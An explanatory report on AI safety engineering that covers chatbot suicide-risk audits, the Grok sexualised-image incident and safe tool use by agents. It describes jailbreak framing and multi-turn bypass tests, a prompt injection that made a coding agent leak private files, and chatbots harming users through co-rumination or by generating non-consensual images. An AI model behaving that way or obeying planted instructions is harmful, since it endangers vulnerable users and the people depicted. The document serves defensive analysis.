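- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The title of the last paper comes from a standard formula for how many independent votes a panel of correlated judges is worth. With k judges and an average correlation r, the number is k / [1 + (k − 1)r]. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is about 2.2.

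A panel can still be useful if one correct member is enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. This doesn't help an exam candidate, who can't know which model to believe, but an app can show a crisis banner whenever any detector raises an alarm. Ash is designed this way, with either safeguard enough to deliver the resources. The drawback is that every added detector brings its own false alarms.

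None of these studies measured suicide detection, and Ash's screen is not a conversational language model, so its correlation with the model could be lower or higher than these figures. The figures are still a good reason not to assume the correlation is zero.

### Four benchmark tests

Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. They ran Ash's conversational model without the classifier, so the tests cover only one branch of the fault tree. GPT-4o graded the replies.

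One test used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by risk. Ash answered directly 11 per cent of the time, and the GPT-5 versions 54 to 68 per cent. The study's abstract describes this as Ash producing less harmful content, but some of the questions are harmless. The lowest-risk questions are about national statistics and gun laws. The GPT-5 versions always answered them, while Ash did so only 5 per cent of the time. On the highest-risk questions, Ash and two of the three GPT-5 versions almost never gave a direct answer. Much of Ash's advantage in the overall average therefore comes from declining low-risk questions.

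The second test is better evidence for Ash. It used 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. About 6 per cent of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 20 to 52 per cent for the GPT-5 versions. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) calls this kind of result unsurprising, since a model trained to detect distress should do better than one trained to do everything. But Ash was easy to influence. When the tester added "This is for a presentation", the share of harmful replies about suicide and self-harm rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent.

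All the models almost always passed the other two tests, one of which was an attempt to get around their restrictions over several turns. Tests this easy can catch a major fault in a new version, but they no longer separate good models from better ones. These tests also cannot provide a realistic miss rate for the fault tree, because researchers chose the prompts.

### Twenty thousand conversations

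For the audit, the team drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. Clinicians could not read them all, so the team used a language model as a judge to check them for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. The judge assessed every conversation four times because its answer could vary between runs.

The team then set aside the conversations that Ash's classifier had caught, since those users had seen the banner. Two clinical psychologists read the rest of the flagged conversations and judged whether there was a real risk and, if so, whether the model had given crisis resources. A third psychologist settled disagreements.

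| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Real risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

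The psychologists found no case in which a user at risk of suicide received no resources. They found three in which a user at risk of self-harm received none, or 0.015 per cent of all conversations and 0.38 per cent of those the judge flagged. In one, the user wrote only the letters "SH" in the last message. In another, the model persuaded the user to contact somebody but gave no number. In the third, it talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a helpline, and the user later thanked it. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, which seems fair for at least the first.

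The audit also found a case in which one safeguard worked when the other failed. A user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and their intensity. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the message, but the model interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources.

### Why the rate is a lower bound

Stamatis and colleagues call their reported failure rate a lower bound because the psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged. If the judge, the classifier and the model all missed a user's hints, the audit counted that conversation as safe. The judge is also a language model, so the evidence on correlated errors applies to it. The messages most likely to get past both of Ash's safeguards may also be the ones the audit is most likely to miss.

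The December rule made this problem worse. A conversation that the judge flagged in one or two of its four runs went to the psychologists in September but not in December. The fall from three failures to none may therefore reflect a narrower search as well as a better product.

The 0.38 per cent is also not the share of users at risk who received nothing, because many flagged conversations contained no real risk. The psychologists confirmed a risk in only 80 of the 344 they read. If all 456 that the classifier caught were real, 536 conversations had a known risk, and the 3 failures were 0.56 per cent of them. If some of the 456 were false alarms, the share is higher.

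The classifier missed at least 80 of those 536, or 15 per cent, roughly three times the illustrative rate in the fault tree. The model then missed 3 of the 80, or 3.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 1 to 11 per cent. So the model seems to have been the stronger safeguard, and a classifier alone would have left many users without resources.

These figures do not show whether the two safeguards failed independently. To find out, the team would need to know how often the model failed in the 456 conversations that the classifier caught. If it failed in 1 per cent of them and in 3.8 per cent of the others, that would suggest a common cause. The team already has the transcripts, so reviewing a few hundred would take little work.

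### What a sample can rule out

Suppose for now that the audit found every failure. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound for missed suicide risks. The rule comes from finding the failure rate p at which the chance of no failures in n conversations falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With no missed suicide risks in 20,000 conversations, the bound is 3/20,000, or 0.015 per cent (about 1 in 6,700).

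For three failures, the calculation asks what average number of failures would produce three or fewer only 5 per cent of the time. If that average is λ, and failures are rare and independent,

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.05,

which gives λ ≈ 7.75. Dividing by 20,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.039 per cent. In a million conversations, the observed rate would mean 150 missed cases of self-harm, and the upper bound would mean about 390.

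The bound holds only if the audit found every miss and people keep using Ash in the same way. The first is doubtful for the reasons above. The second would fail if the company updated the model, or if a hospital began recommending Ash to patients who had just left a psychiatric ward. Stamatis and colleagues warn that the results could differ for such patients.

The bound is also an average over conversations that mostly involved no crisis. 7.75 failures would be 1.4 per cent of the 536 conversations with a known risk. The study doesn't give a separate count of conversations about suicide, so a reader can't calculate the same bound for them.

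### Reading the conversations that nobody flagged

In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) took a step that the Ash audit left out. They studied jAImes, a free German chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease from 221 selected documents. It had 2,035 conversations in its first 129 days of normal operation.

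A language model read all of them and flagged 212 for review. The team added 12 more because of user feedback, then selected 45 for two neurologists, who confirmed 5 critical failures. Three of these involved suicidal thoughts. In two of the three, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but did not follow its crisis procedure properly. In the third, a user expressed suicidal thoughts soon after a diagnosis and received no crisis contacts. The chatbot's prompt contained instructions for this situation, but the chatbot had no separate classifier like Ash's to catch the failure.

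The neurologists then read 100 random conversations from the 1,803 that the language model had rated "good", and found critical errors in four. In all four, the errors concerned drugs, such as an unsuitable recommendation for a patient with dementia. This is a rate of 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations would contain critical errors (plausibly 29 to 177), whereas the flags had led the team to only five.

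Some of these misses may have a common cause. Mistral made both the model that screened the conversations and the one that composed answers from the documents, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. The developer of jAImes and the president of the foundation that runs it helped write the paper, but the two neurologists had no ties to either.

The drug errors are little evidence of how many suicidal users the screening missed. The neurologists found no missed suicidal users in their 100 conversations, but by the 3/n rule that only rules out a rate above 3 per cent. For Ash, the judge left 19,200 conversations unflagged. If psychologists read 300 of them at random and found no failures, by the same rule there could still be as many as 192 among the rest. Reading 3,000 would reduce that to about 19. It would take less reading to start with the December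 conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice, which are more likely to contain a real risk.

Reviews like these come too late to help the person in the conversation. Lange and colleagues screened the transcripts only after the 129 days, and jAImes is anonymous, so nobody could contact the user who had received no help. The review led the team to strengthen the crisis procedure, which worked when they repeated that conversation.

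### Harm that builds over sessions

A chatbot can give a user the right helpline number and still make them worse. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of harm with 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. Each patient was a language model with a written history and ten ratings, such as hopelessness and craving, that it updated after every chatbot message. The patients had up to four weekly sessions, and the simulation generated what happened to them between sessions. Many patients dropped out, so the team ran 369 of the 720 planned sessions.

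The most worrying pattern was co-rumination, in which the chatbot and the patient go over the same painful thoughts without moving towards a solution. In one case, a patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The chatbot kept discussing how to move through the mine, and the patient's replies became more hopeless with each turn. Many of the chatbot's replies sounded sympathetic when read individually.

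Ash's classifier is poorly suited to catching this. It checks the user's messages for signs of suicide or self-harm, and someone who is slowly losing hope may never write a message that contains them. It also cannot check the chatbot's replies, a limitation that comes with keeping it independent of the model. The audit had the same limit, because it counted a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared, whatever else the model wrote.

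The simulation is better evidence that this pattern can occur than of how often it does. Clinicians and students rated the realism of the patients at 3.8 out of 5. But the patients who only read an official booklet about drinking had 489 bad outcomes, more than twice the 217 of those who talked to ordinary ChatGPT. The booklet probably didn't do that much harm. The simulated patients may get worse unless somebody talks to them, and the study had no untreated group to check this. Comparing ChatGPT with and without a therapy prompt avoids that problem, because both groups of patients talked to a chatbot. Detailed instructions to act as a therapist raised ChatGPT's total from 217 to 362, so a maker should test a therapy prompt before assuming that it makes a model safer.

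Other simulations capture only part of the process. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 real cases of serious harm and found that 37 per cent of the graded replies made the situation worse. They graded each reply without the earlier conversation, so they could not identify a reply that was harmful only because it repeated the ten before it. The scenarios were also based on cases of serious harm, so the 37 per cent figure does not describe ordinary use.

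*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whole conversations with simulated users at risk of suicide, using an automated judge that agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. But the test treats each conversation as independent and leaves out everything on the screen except the chatbot's text, so it could assess Ash's model but not Ash's banner or any harm that builds from week to week.

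Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations by the research group Transluce. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most would still help with a task such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Signs of distress may appear several messages before the request, so a detector that checks one message at a time can miss them.

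A safeguard against gradual harm would need to read both sides of the conversation and compare sessions. It could, for example, alert a clinician when a user's messages became more hopeless over several weeks. It would be less independent of the chatbot than the classifier is, because a persuasive reply from the chatbot could mislead it too. A short weekly mood questionnaire would avoid that problem, since the app could score the answers without a language model, but it would work only for users who filled it in honestly.

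## Grok and sexualised images of real people

The people most at risk from Ash are its users, but an image editor can also hurt people who have never used it, because anyone can give it a photograph of somebody else. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures, which Grok's account posted publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X.

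### From launch to block

The editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Two days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok's account posted from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

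*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers are doing. X's safety team made its first statement that Saturday. It said the company removed illegal content, suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement, and that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. According to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, the statement contained no apology and announced no changes to the tool.

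On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that this rule covered all users in every country, while a second rule, against generating such pictures, applied only where they are illegal. The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Journalists who had asked questions earlier received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

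### How many images

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and another to classify images as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts from this AI-assisted analysis. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. The group then scaled these counts up to a total of about 4.62 million images:

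all sexualised images: 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

of children: 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The second estimate is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents the middle of that range as a minimum.

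The two totals differ partly because CCDH also counted men and children. It classed pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, which would include Musk's picture of himself. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or establish whether anyone had consented. CCDH's total of 3 million is therefore not a count of illegal images.

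AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period, from 25 December to 1 January. Of the roughly 20,000 images sampled, 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 per cent showed someone Google's Gemini model classified as appearing 18 or younger. The 2 per cent includes 18-year-olds and is not limited to sexualised images, so it doesn't contradict CCDH's 0.5 per cent. Researchers' estimates of the share of sexualised images differ, but even the lowest means an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

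### Building the bow-tie

A bow-tie starts with a hazard, which here is a tool that can alter photographs of real people. The central event is the moment the operator loses control of the hazard, before the worst harm has happened. Here, that happens when the tool generates a sexualised image of a real person who has not consented. A child cannot consent, so any sexualised image of a real child counts.

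Three causes lead to this event from the left:

- A user wants to humiliate or harass a particular person.
- Users copy a trend that they see on X.
- The software mistakes a child for an adult, or sexualises a picture without anyone asking it to.

Three consequences follow on the right:

- Grok's account posts the image, often under the victim's own post, where friends and colleagues can see it.
- Other people copy the image to places that X doesn't control.
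- The person in the picture suffers distress or harassment, perhaps for years.

A barrier may protect only some of the lines in the diagram. For example, the threat of suspension may deter people who are following a trend, but it will have less effect on a determined harasser with a disposable account and none on software errors.

The last step is to ask what could weaken each barrier. Engineers call these conditions degradation factors, and each may need its own safeguard. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) similarly counts a safeguard's inadequacies among the sources of risk.

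The table places X's measures on the diagram and judges them by the three conditions for a barrier:

| Measure | Acts | Effective | Independent | Checkable | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers only | Before the image exists | Partly | Yes | Yes | Abusers can pay |
| Block on edits of real people | Before | Partly | Doubtful | With difficulty | Clothing just outside the rule, other versions of Grok |
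| Block by country | Before | Weakly | Doubtful | Partly | Disguised locations, victims in other countries |
| Removal of posts | After | Partly | Mostly | By sampling | Late reports, saved copies |
| Suspension and reports to police | After | Weakly | Mostly | Mainly by X | New accounts |

### Barriers before the image

The subscriber limit significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. It doesn't depend on the image model, because the software only checks whether the user has paid. The AI Track's *X Moves to Block Grok* (2026) reports that X presented the limit as a way to hold users accountable, which makes some sense because a payment is easier to trace than a free account. But the limit only reduces the number of possible abusers and does not stop those who pay. In a statement accompanying NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised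 imagery*, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it an insult that Grok would still make such images for people willing to pay.

The block on edits comes closer to the central event. The Washington Times (2026) mentions multiple reports on 15 January that the block was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in other close-fitting clothes. The rule depends on what counts as revealing, and clothing is as open-ended as the Meal-bot's ingredients. X has not explained how the block works. If it relies on the image model's judgement, a request that confuses the model may also get past the block.

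The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualised images of people even after users said the subjects did not consent. The article doesn't date the tests, so the results may not apply to the current software.

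Blocking by country depends on where the user is, but the victim may live somewhere else. Someone in a country with no relevant law could make a picture of a woman in Britain, and her colleagues could see it there. A user can also disguise their location with a virtual private network, a service that routes traffic through another country. The country block presumably has to recognise the same kind of picture as the edit block, so failing to recognise a picture could defeat both blocks, a common-cause failure.

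Outsiders have trouble checking either block. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation's research into such images. The law rightly prevents direct tests for pictures of children, because even possessing an artificial sexual image of a child is a crime in Britain. A broader rule that the tool must refuse every edit of a photograph showing a child would be easier to audit, because testers could check it with harmless requests, such as changing the background.

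### Barriers after the image

In its first statement, X offered just removal, suspension and reports to the police, all of which act only after an image exists. Grok had posted most of the 4.4 million images by the time X added the subscriber limit.

CCDH found that on 15 January, a week after its sampling period ended, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still public on X. If the sample was representative, about 6,700 of the estimated 23,300 such images were still public. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that after X removed a post, its image remained available to anyone with the direct address. X could have fixed this by deleting the image file along with the post, but it cannot delete copies that people have saved.

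A deadline for removal helps but has limits. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) reports that American and British rules now require platforms to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. At the average rate of the surge, Grok would have posted about 400,000 more sexualised images of women in 48 hours. The paper also criticises the EU's rules for relying on victims to find and report the images, which a woman cannot do if she doesn't know they exist.

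Search engines can prolong the harm too. In an audit of deepfake websites, Shultz and colleagues found 46 members of the European Parliament who were named in search results even though the content had gone or may never have existed. They want search engines to drop all results for a website once the authorities have seized it. This would be a useful mitigating barrier because it would not require each victim to file a report.

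Suspending an account can prevent the user from making another such picture, but only if opening a new account is difficult. In that case, suspension also belongs on the left of the diagram. It does nothing about the picture that led to the suspension.

### Removing or narrowing the function

X could have turned off Grok's image tool until it had working safeguards. Removing the function meets the three conditions better than any of X's measures. If the software has no route from a photograph to an edited picture, no wording can produce one, and an auditor can confirm that the route is gone. ISO/IEC's order of remedies places product changes like this one before any guard. The main weakness of removal is that the same function may survive elsewhere, as it did in Grok's app and website, or return when a competitor offers it.

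Removal would also have stopped people from using Grok to repair old family portraits, change a background or mock a politician, although many could have turned to another program. On CCDH's figures, about 1.6 million of the images in those 11 days were not sexualised, and some of the sexualised ones may have been jokes or pictures that people made of themselves.

A temporary shutdown would have been much less disruptive. If X had switched the tool off at the end of 3 January, the day of its first statement, instead of limiting it on 8 January, it would have prevented about a million sexualised images of women, based on the average rate during the surge. Ordinary users would have lost about 170,000 images over the same five days, based on the rate before the surge. Even if all of those were harmless, the shutdown looks like the better choice.

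For the longer term, X had several ways to narrow the function:

- Grok could refuse to edit a photograph that someone else has posted. This would stop people from altering a picture directly under the victim's post, though they could still save it and upload it themselves.
- Grok could send the result to the user privately. This would slow the trend, because fewer people would see the pictures, but the picture would still exist.
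- Grok could refuse to change the clothing or body of anyone in a photograph. Clothes shops and people trying out outfits would lose a useful tool.
- Grok could refuse to edit any photograph that contains a person. This would also stop people from retouching their own portraits, but the software would only have to detect a person, which is much easier than judging consent, age or how revealing an outfit is.

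The third option would probably have been the best compromise at launch. It still depends on software to recognise what a request would do, but its boundary is well away from the harmful pictures, so a mistake near the boundary would usually produce something harmless, such as a picture of the person in a different jacket.

### Was it foreseeable?

A HAZOP team would probably have found this hazard in its first session. Applying the guideword "other than" to the photograph sent to the editor would have led the team to consider a photograph of someone other than the user. They would then only have had to ask why anyone would want to alter it to identify the risk of sexualised images.

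The answer to that question was already clear from similar products. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people in 2023. Software for undressing people in photographs also existed. According to TechSpot (2026), xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok in August 2025, designed to produce adult content. After adding it, xAI could hardly have thought that Grok was unable to make sexual images.

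The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as one of the largest platforms, to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk that was under control. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or closely tied to it. Leaving it out resembles drawing a system's boundary in a way that excludes the dangerous component. She also cites internal documents that suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

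The speed of the surge was harder to predict than the misuse. Few analysts would have forecast a 14-fold increase in nine days, or that the company's owner would help start it. A limited release to a few thousand users would have revealed the misuse but perhaps not the trend, because a trend needs a large audience. xAI has not published the results of any fuller assessment carried out before the launch.

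### What the authorities did

Regulators reacted within days, but the main investigations have lasted most of a year. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Its questions include whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). California announced an investigation on 14 January, and some countries banned Grok. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

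On 26 January, the European Commission announced a similar case in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case covers whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised". Vergnolle's article of 3 December treats the case as still undecided.

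British law limited Ofcom's investigation. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users can share with each other, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone version of Grok. On the same day, the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, which includes the safeguards against generating such images. On 6 February, creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent became a crime in Britain, where sharing one was already illegal.

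On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). X had by then fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation, although The News International described this news as new restrictions on Grok. Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings and promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

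Lawmakers have meanwhile moved towards prevention, the left side of the bow-tie. An EU ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent took effect in early December 2026, and *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa* (Simões, 2026) links it to the Grok case. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones. Her criticism is fair in X's case, but the Digital Services Act puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues found that most such images are on small sites. A ban on the tools could reach some of those sites' suppliers, but it will work less well against models that people can download and run themselves.

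### Where a bow-tie misleads

A bow-tie diagram has only one central event, and the choice of event determines which barriers the analyst looks for. If the event is "X publishes a sexualised image", the diagram leaves out images that someone makes privately in Grok's app. The Online Safety Act has a similar gap, because it mostly covers sharing. If the central event is instead the creation of the image, the diagram covers the app too. Other harms need separate diagrams. For example, AI Forensics also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's images, which a barrier that recognises revealing clothes would not stop.

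The diagram also runs from left to right, so it cannot show a consequence that becomes a cause. On X, each public image advertised the tool to other users, some of whom then made their own. Removing posts quickly would therefore have prevented some later images as well as limiting the damage from earlier ones. An analyst who considered each line separately would underestimate the value of removal during a surge. STPA handles such loops better because its diagrams include feedback.

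Barriers can affect each other too. Restricting Grok's account on X may push some users to the app, where fewer people see the resulting images but nobody outside the company can count them. A fall in public images would then overstate the improvement.

The neat rows of barriers also tempt people to count them instead of measuring them. Suppose that people make 100,000 requests for such images, the subscriber limit stops 90 per cent of them, and the edit block stops 80 per cent of the rest. Then

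100,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2,000 images

still come into existence. If 29 per cent of them are still public a week later, as in CCDH's sample of children's images, 580 remain. Two more removal systems, each as good as the first and independent of it, would reduce that to about 49. The diagram would then have five barriers and very few images left online, but Grok would still have made all 2,000. Improving the edit block so that it stops 98 per cent of the requests that reach it would cut the number made to 200, without adding a single box to the diagram.

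The figures of 90, 80 and 98 per cent are invented, because X has not published how many requests each barrier stops. X could measure this by recording how many requests each barrier receives and having people check a sample of those that got through.

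## Agents that use tools

An AI agent is a language model connected to other programs, called tools, which can read a calendar, send an email or change a database. It may take dozens of actions to carry out one request. On X, one request to Grok produced one picture, so a barrier could check each picture by itself. Checking each of an agent's actions by itself is not enough, because an action that is safe at one moment can do harm after another action.

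### The tool loop

Ordinary software around the model runs a loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, a description of the tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs.
3. If the model has written a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
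4. The loop starts again and continues until the model writes a final answer.

The record keeps growing, so the result of one call can affect every later one. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led a coding agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Coding agents routinely read files and publish code, so neither call would look suspicious by itself.

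An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible sequences of two calls and about 10 trillion (20¹⁰) sequences of ten, even ignoring the inputs to each call. A team could review all 400 two-call sequences, but not the 10 trillion longer ones. Tools have also become easy to add because many follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

### A medical appointment in a work email

Doshi and colleagues work through a small example, an assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has one tool to list all events, one to change an event and one to send an email.

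The user adds an event called "STD treatment appointment" from noon to 1 pm the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The assistant offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The assistant then emails the user's colleagues about the change and includes details of the appointment.

Nobody attacked the assistant, and every tool worked as designed. Removing one of the tools would have prevented the leak, but the assistant needs all three to do its job. A second model could check each email for sensitive content, but it might block "STD treatment" and fail to recognise that "Dr Patel, third floor" is also sensitive.

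### STPA from losses to scenarios

STPA starts with losses, then works back to the unsafe commands that could cause them and the scenarios that could lead to those commands. Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the method can expose causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the process to agents and begin with the people involved:

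1. **Stakeholders.** The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones.
2. **Values.** The user values privacy. The others want to hear about changes in time.
3. **Losses.** Turning the values around gives a leak of private information and late news of a change.
4. **Unsafe behaviour.** The assistant could put private information in an email, or move a meeting without telling anyone.
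5. **Requirements.** The team decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements to prevent them.

The first requirement is that emails about a change include only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. The second is that the assistant promptly tells all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

This version goes straight from losses to behaviour, without STPA's control diagram or its table of unsafe commands. Both are easy to add for such a small product. In the diagram, the user commands the assistant, which commands the calendar and the email program. The calendar sends events back. If the assistant doesn't show the user its emails, the diagram is missing feedback, because the user approves the new time but never sees the message to Bob.

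The table below applies STPA's four kinds of unsafe command. The entries are illustrative.

| Command | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an event | The clash remains | The assistant moves a job interview | It moves the meeting before the user agrees | It moves the meeting again with every new clash |
| Send an email | Bob turns up at noon | The email names the appointment | Bob hears the new time before the calendar accepts it | The assistant emails two of five attendees and stops |

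The last stage is to identify why the assistant might give such a command. It might name the appointment because the model received the whole calendar as one text, with nothing to mark which parts Bob may see. It might also follow an instruction an outsider had hidden in an invitation. Marking the data better would help with the first cause, and ignoring instructions from outsiders would help with the second. A language model could also draft the table, as in the work of Tetteh and colleagues, with the usual risk that nobody notices a missing row.

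### Two specifications and four kinds of rule

A program cannot check a requirement such as "no private information", because somebody has to judge what is private. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite each requirement as a specification about data and tool calls:

- All details of an event are private to anyone who is not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, although the user may confirm what is private. An email must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
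- After every change to an event, the assistant must immediately send one email to each attendee.

The privacy specification removes the need for medical judgement. The software can check whether Bob is on the appointment's list of attendees without any information about STDs. This simpler rule can be too strict or too permissive. The assistant could not tell Bob about a concert that the user would happily mention, but it could send him a sensitive note that the user had typed into the meeting's description.

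The table of unsafe commands also shows gaps in the two specifications. An assistant that moved a job interview, or moved one meeting five times, would satisfy both specifications as long as it sent the emails.

Four kinds of rule then enforce the specifications:

- **Block:** private data may never flow into an email.
- **Require:** an email to each attendee must follow each change.
- **Allow:** the first email to each attendee after a change needs no confirmation.
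- **Ask the user:** the assistant needs the user's confirmation before it includes private information in an email.

The examples for blocking and asking overlap, so the software also needs an order of priority. It should probably block the email unless the user has confirmed it. Doshi and colleagues insist that something outside the agent enforce the rules by intercepting each call before it runs.

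### Labels that travel with the data

To enforce the privacy specification, the software has to know where the text of an email came from. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and copies it to anything derived from that data. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, describe a label that lists everyone who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result:

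appointment: {user}

meeting: {user, Bob}

text based on both: {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

The software allows an email only if every recipient is on the list for its contents, a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "permitted flow". Bob is not on the list for the combined text, so the software blocks the email whatever its wording. A second label can record whether the data came from a trusted source. Anything based on even one untrusted source is labeled untrusted, and the software can stop it from triggering important actions. In the GitHub case, this rule could have stopped the planted instructions from leading to publication.

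However, applying the labels strictly would stop the calendar assistant from working. The assistant has to read the whole calendar to find a clash, so everything the model writes afterwards carries the label {user}. Even the new time depends on private information, since the meeting moves to 3 pm only because the user is busy at noon. One specification then forbids the email to Bob that the other requires. Waymo's rules about school buses and priority vehicles conflicted in a similar way.

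Doshi and colleagues suggest that the software could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, use a template approved in advance, or ask the user. A template that ordinary code fills with the meeting's title and new time looks best for this assistant. The user's agreement to the move could count as permission to reveal the new time, but not the reason for the move.

Someone also has to supply the labels. MCP has only optional hints about what a tool does, and it advises developers not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring each tool to declare whether it can read or write, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is verified. A label can also be "unsure", which could lead the software to ask the user.

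### What the Alloy check shows

The team tested these ideas in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps, up to a set length, for violations of a stated rule. The team described the tools, the messages and their labels, and defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that should not receive it.

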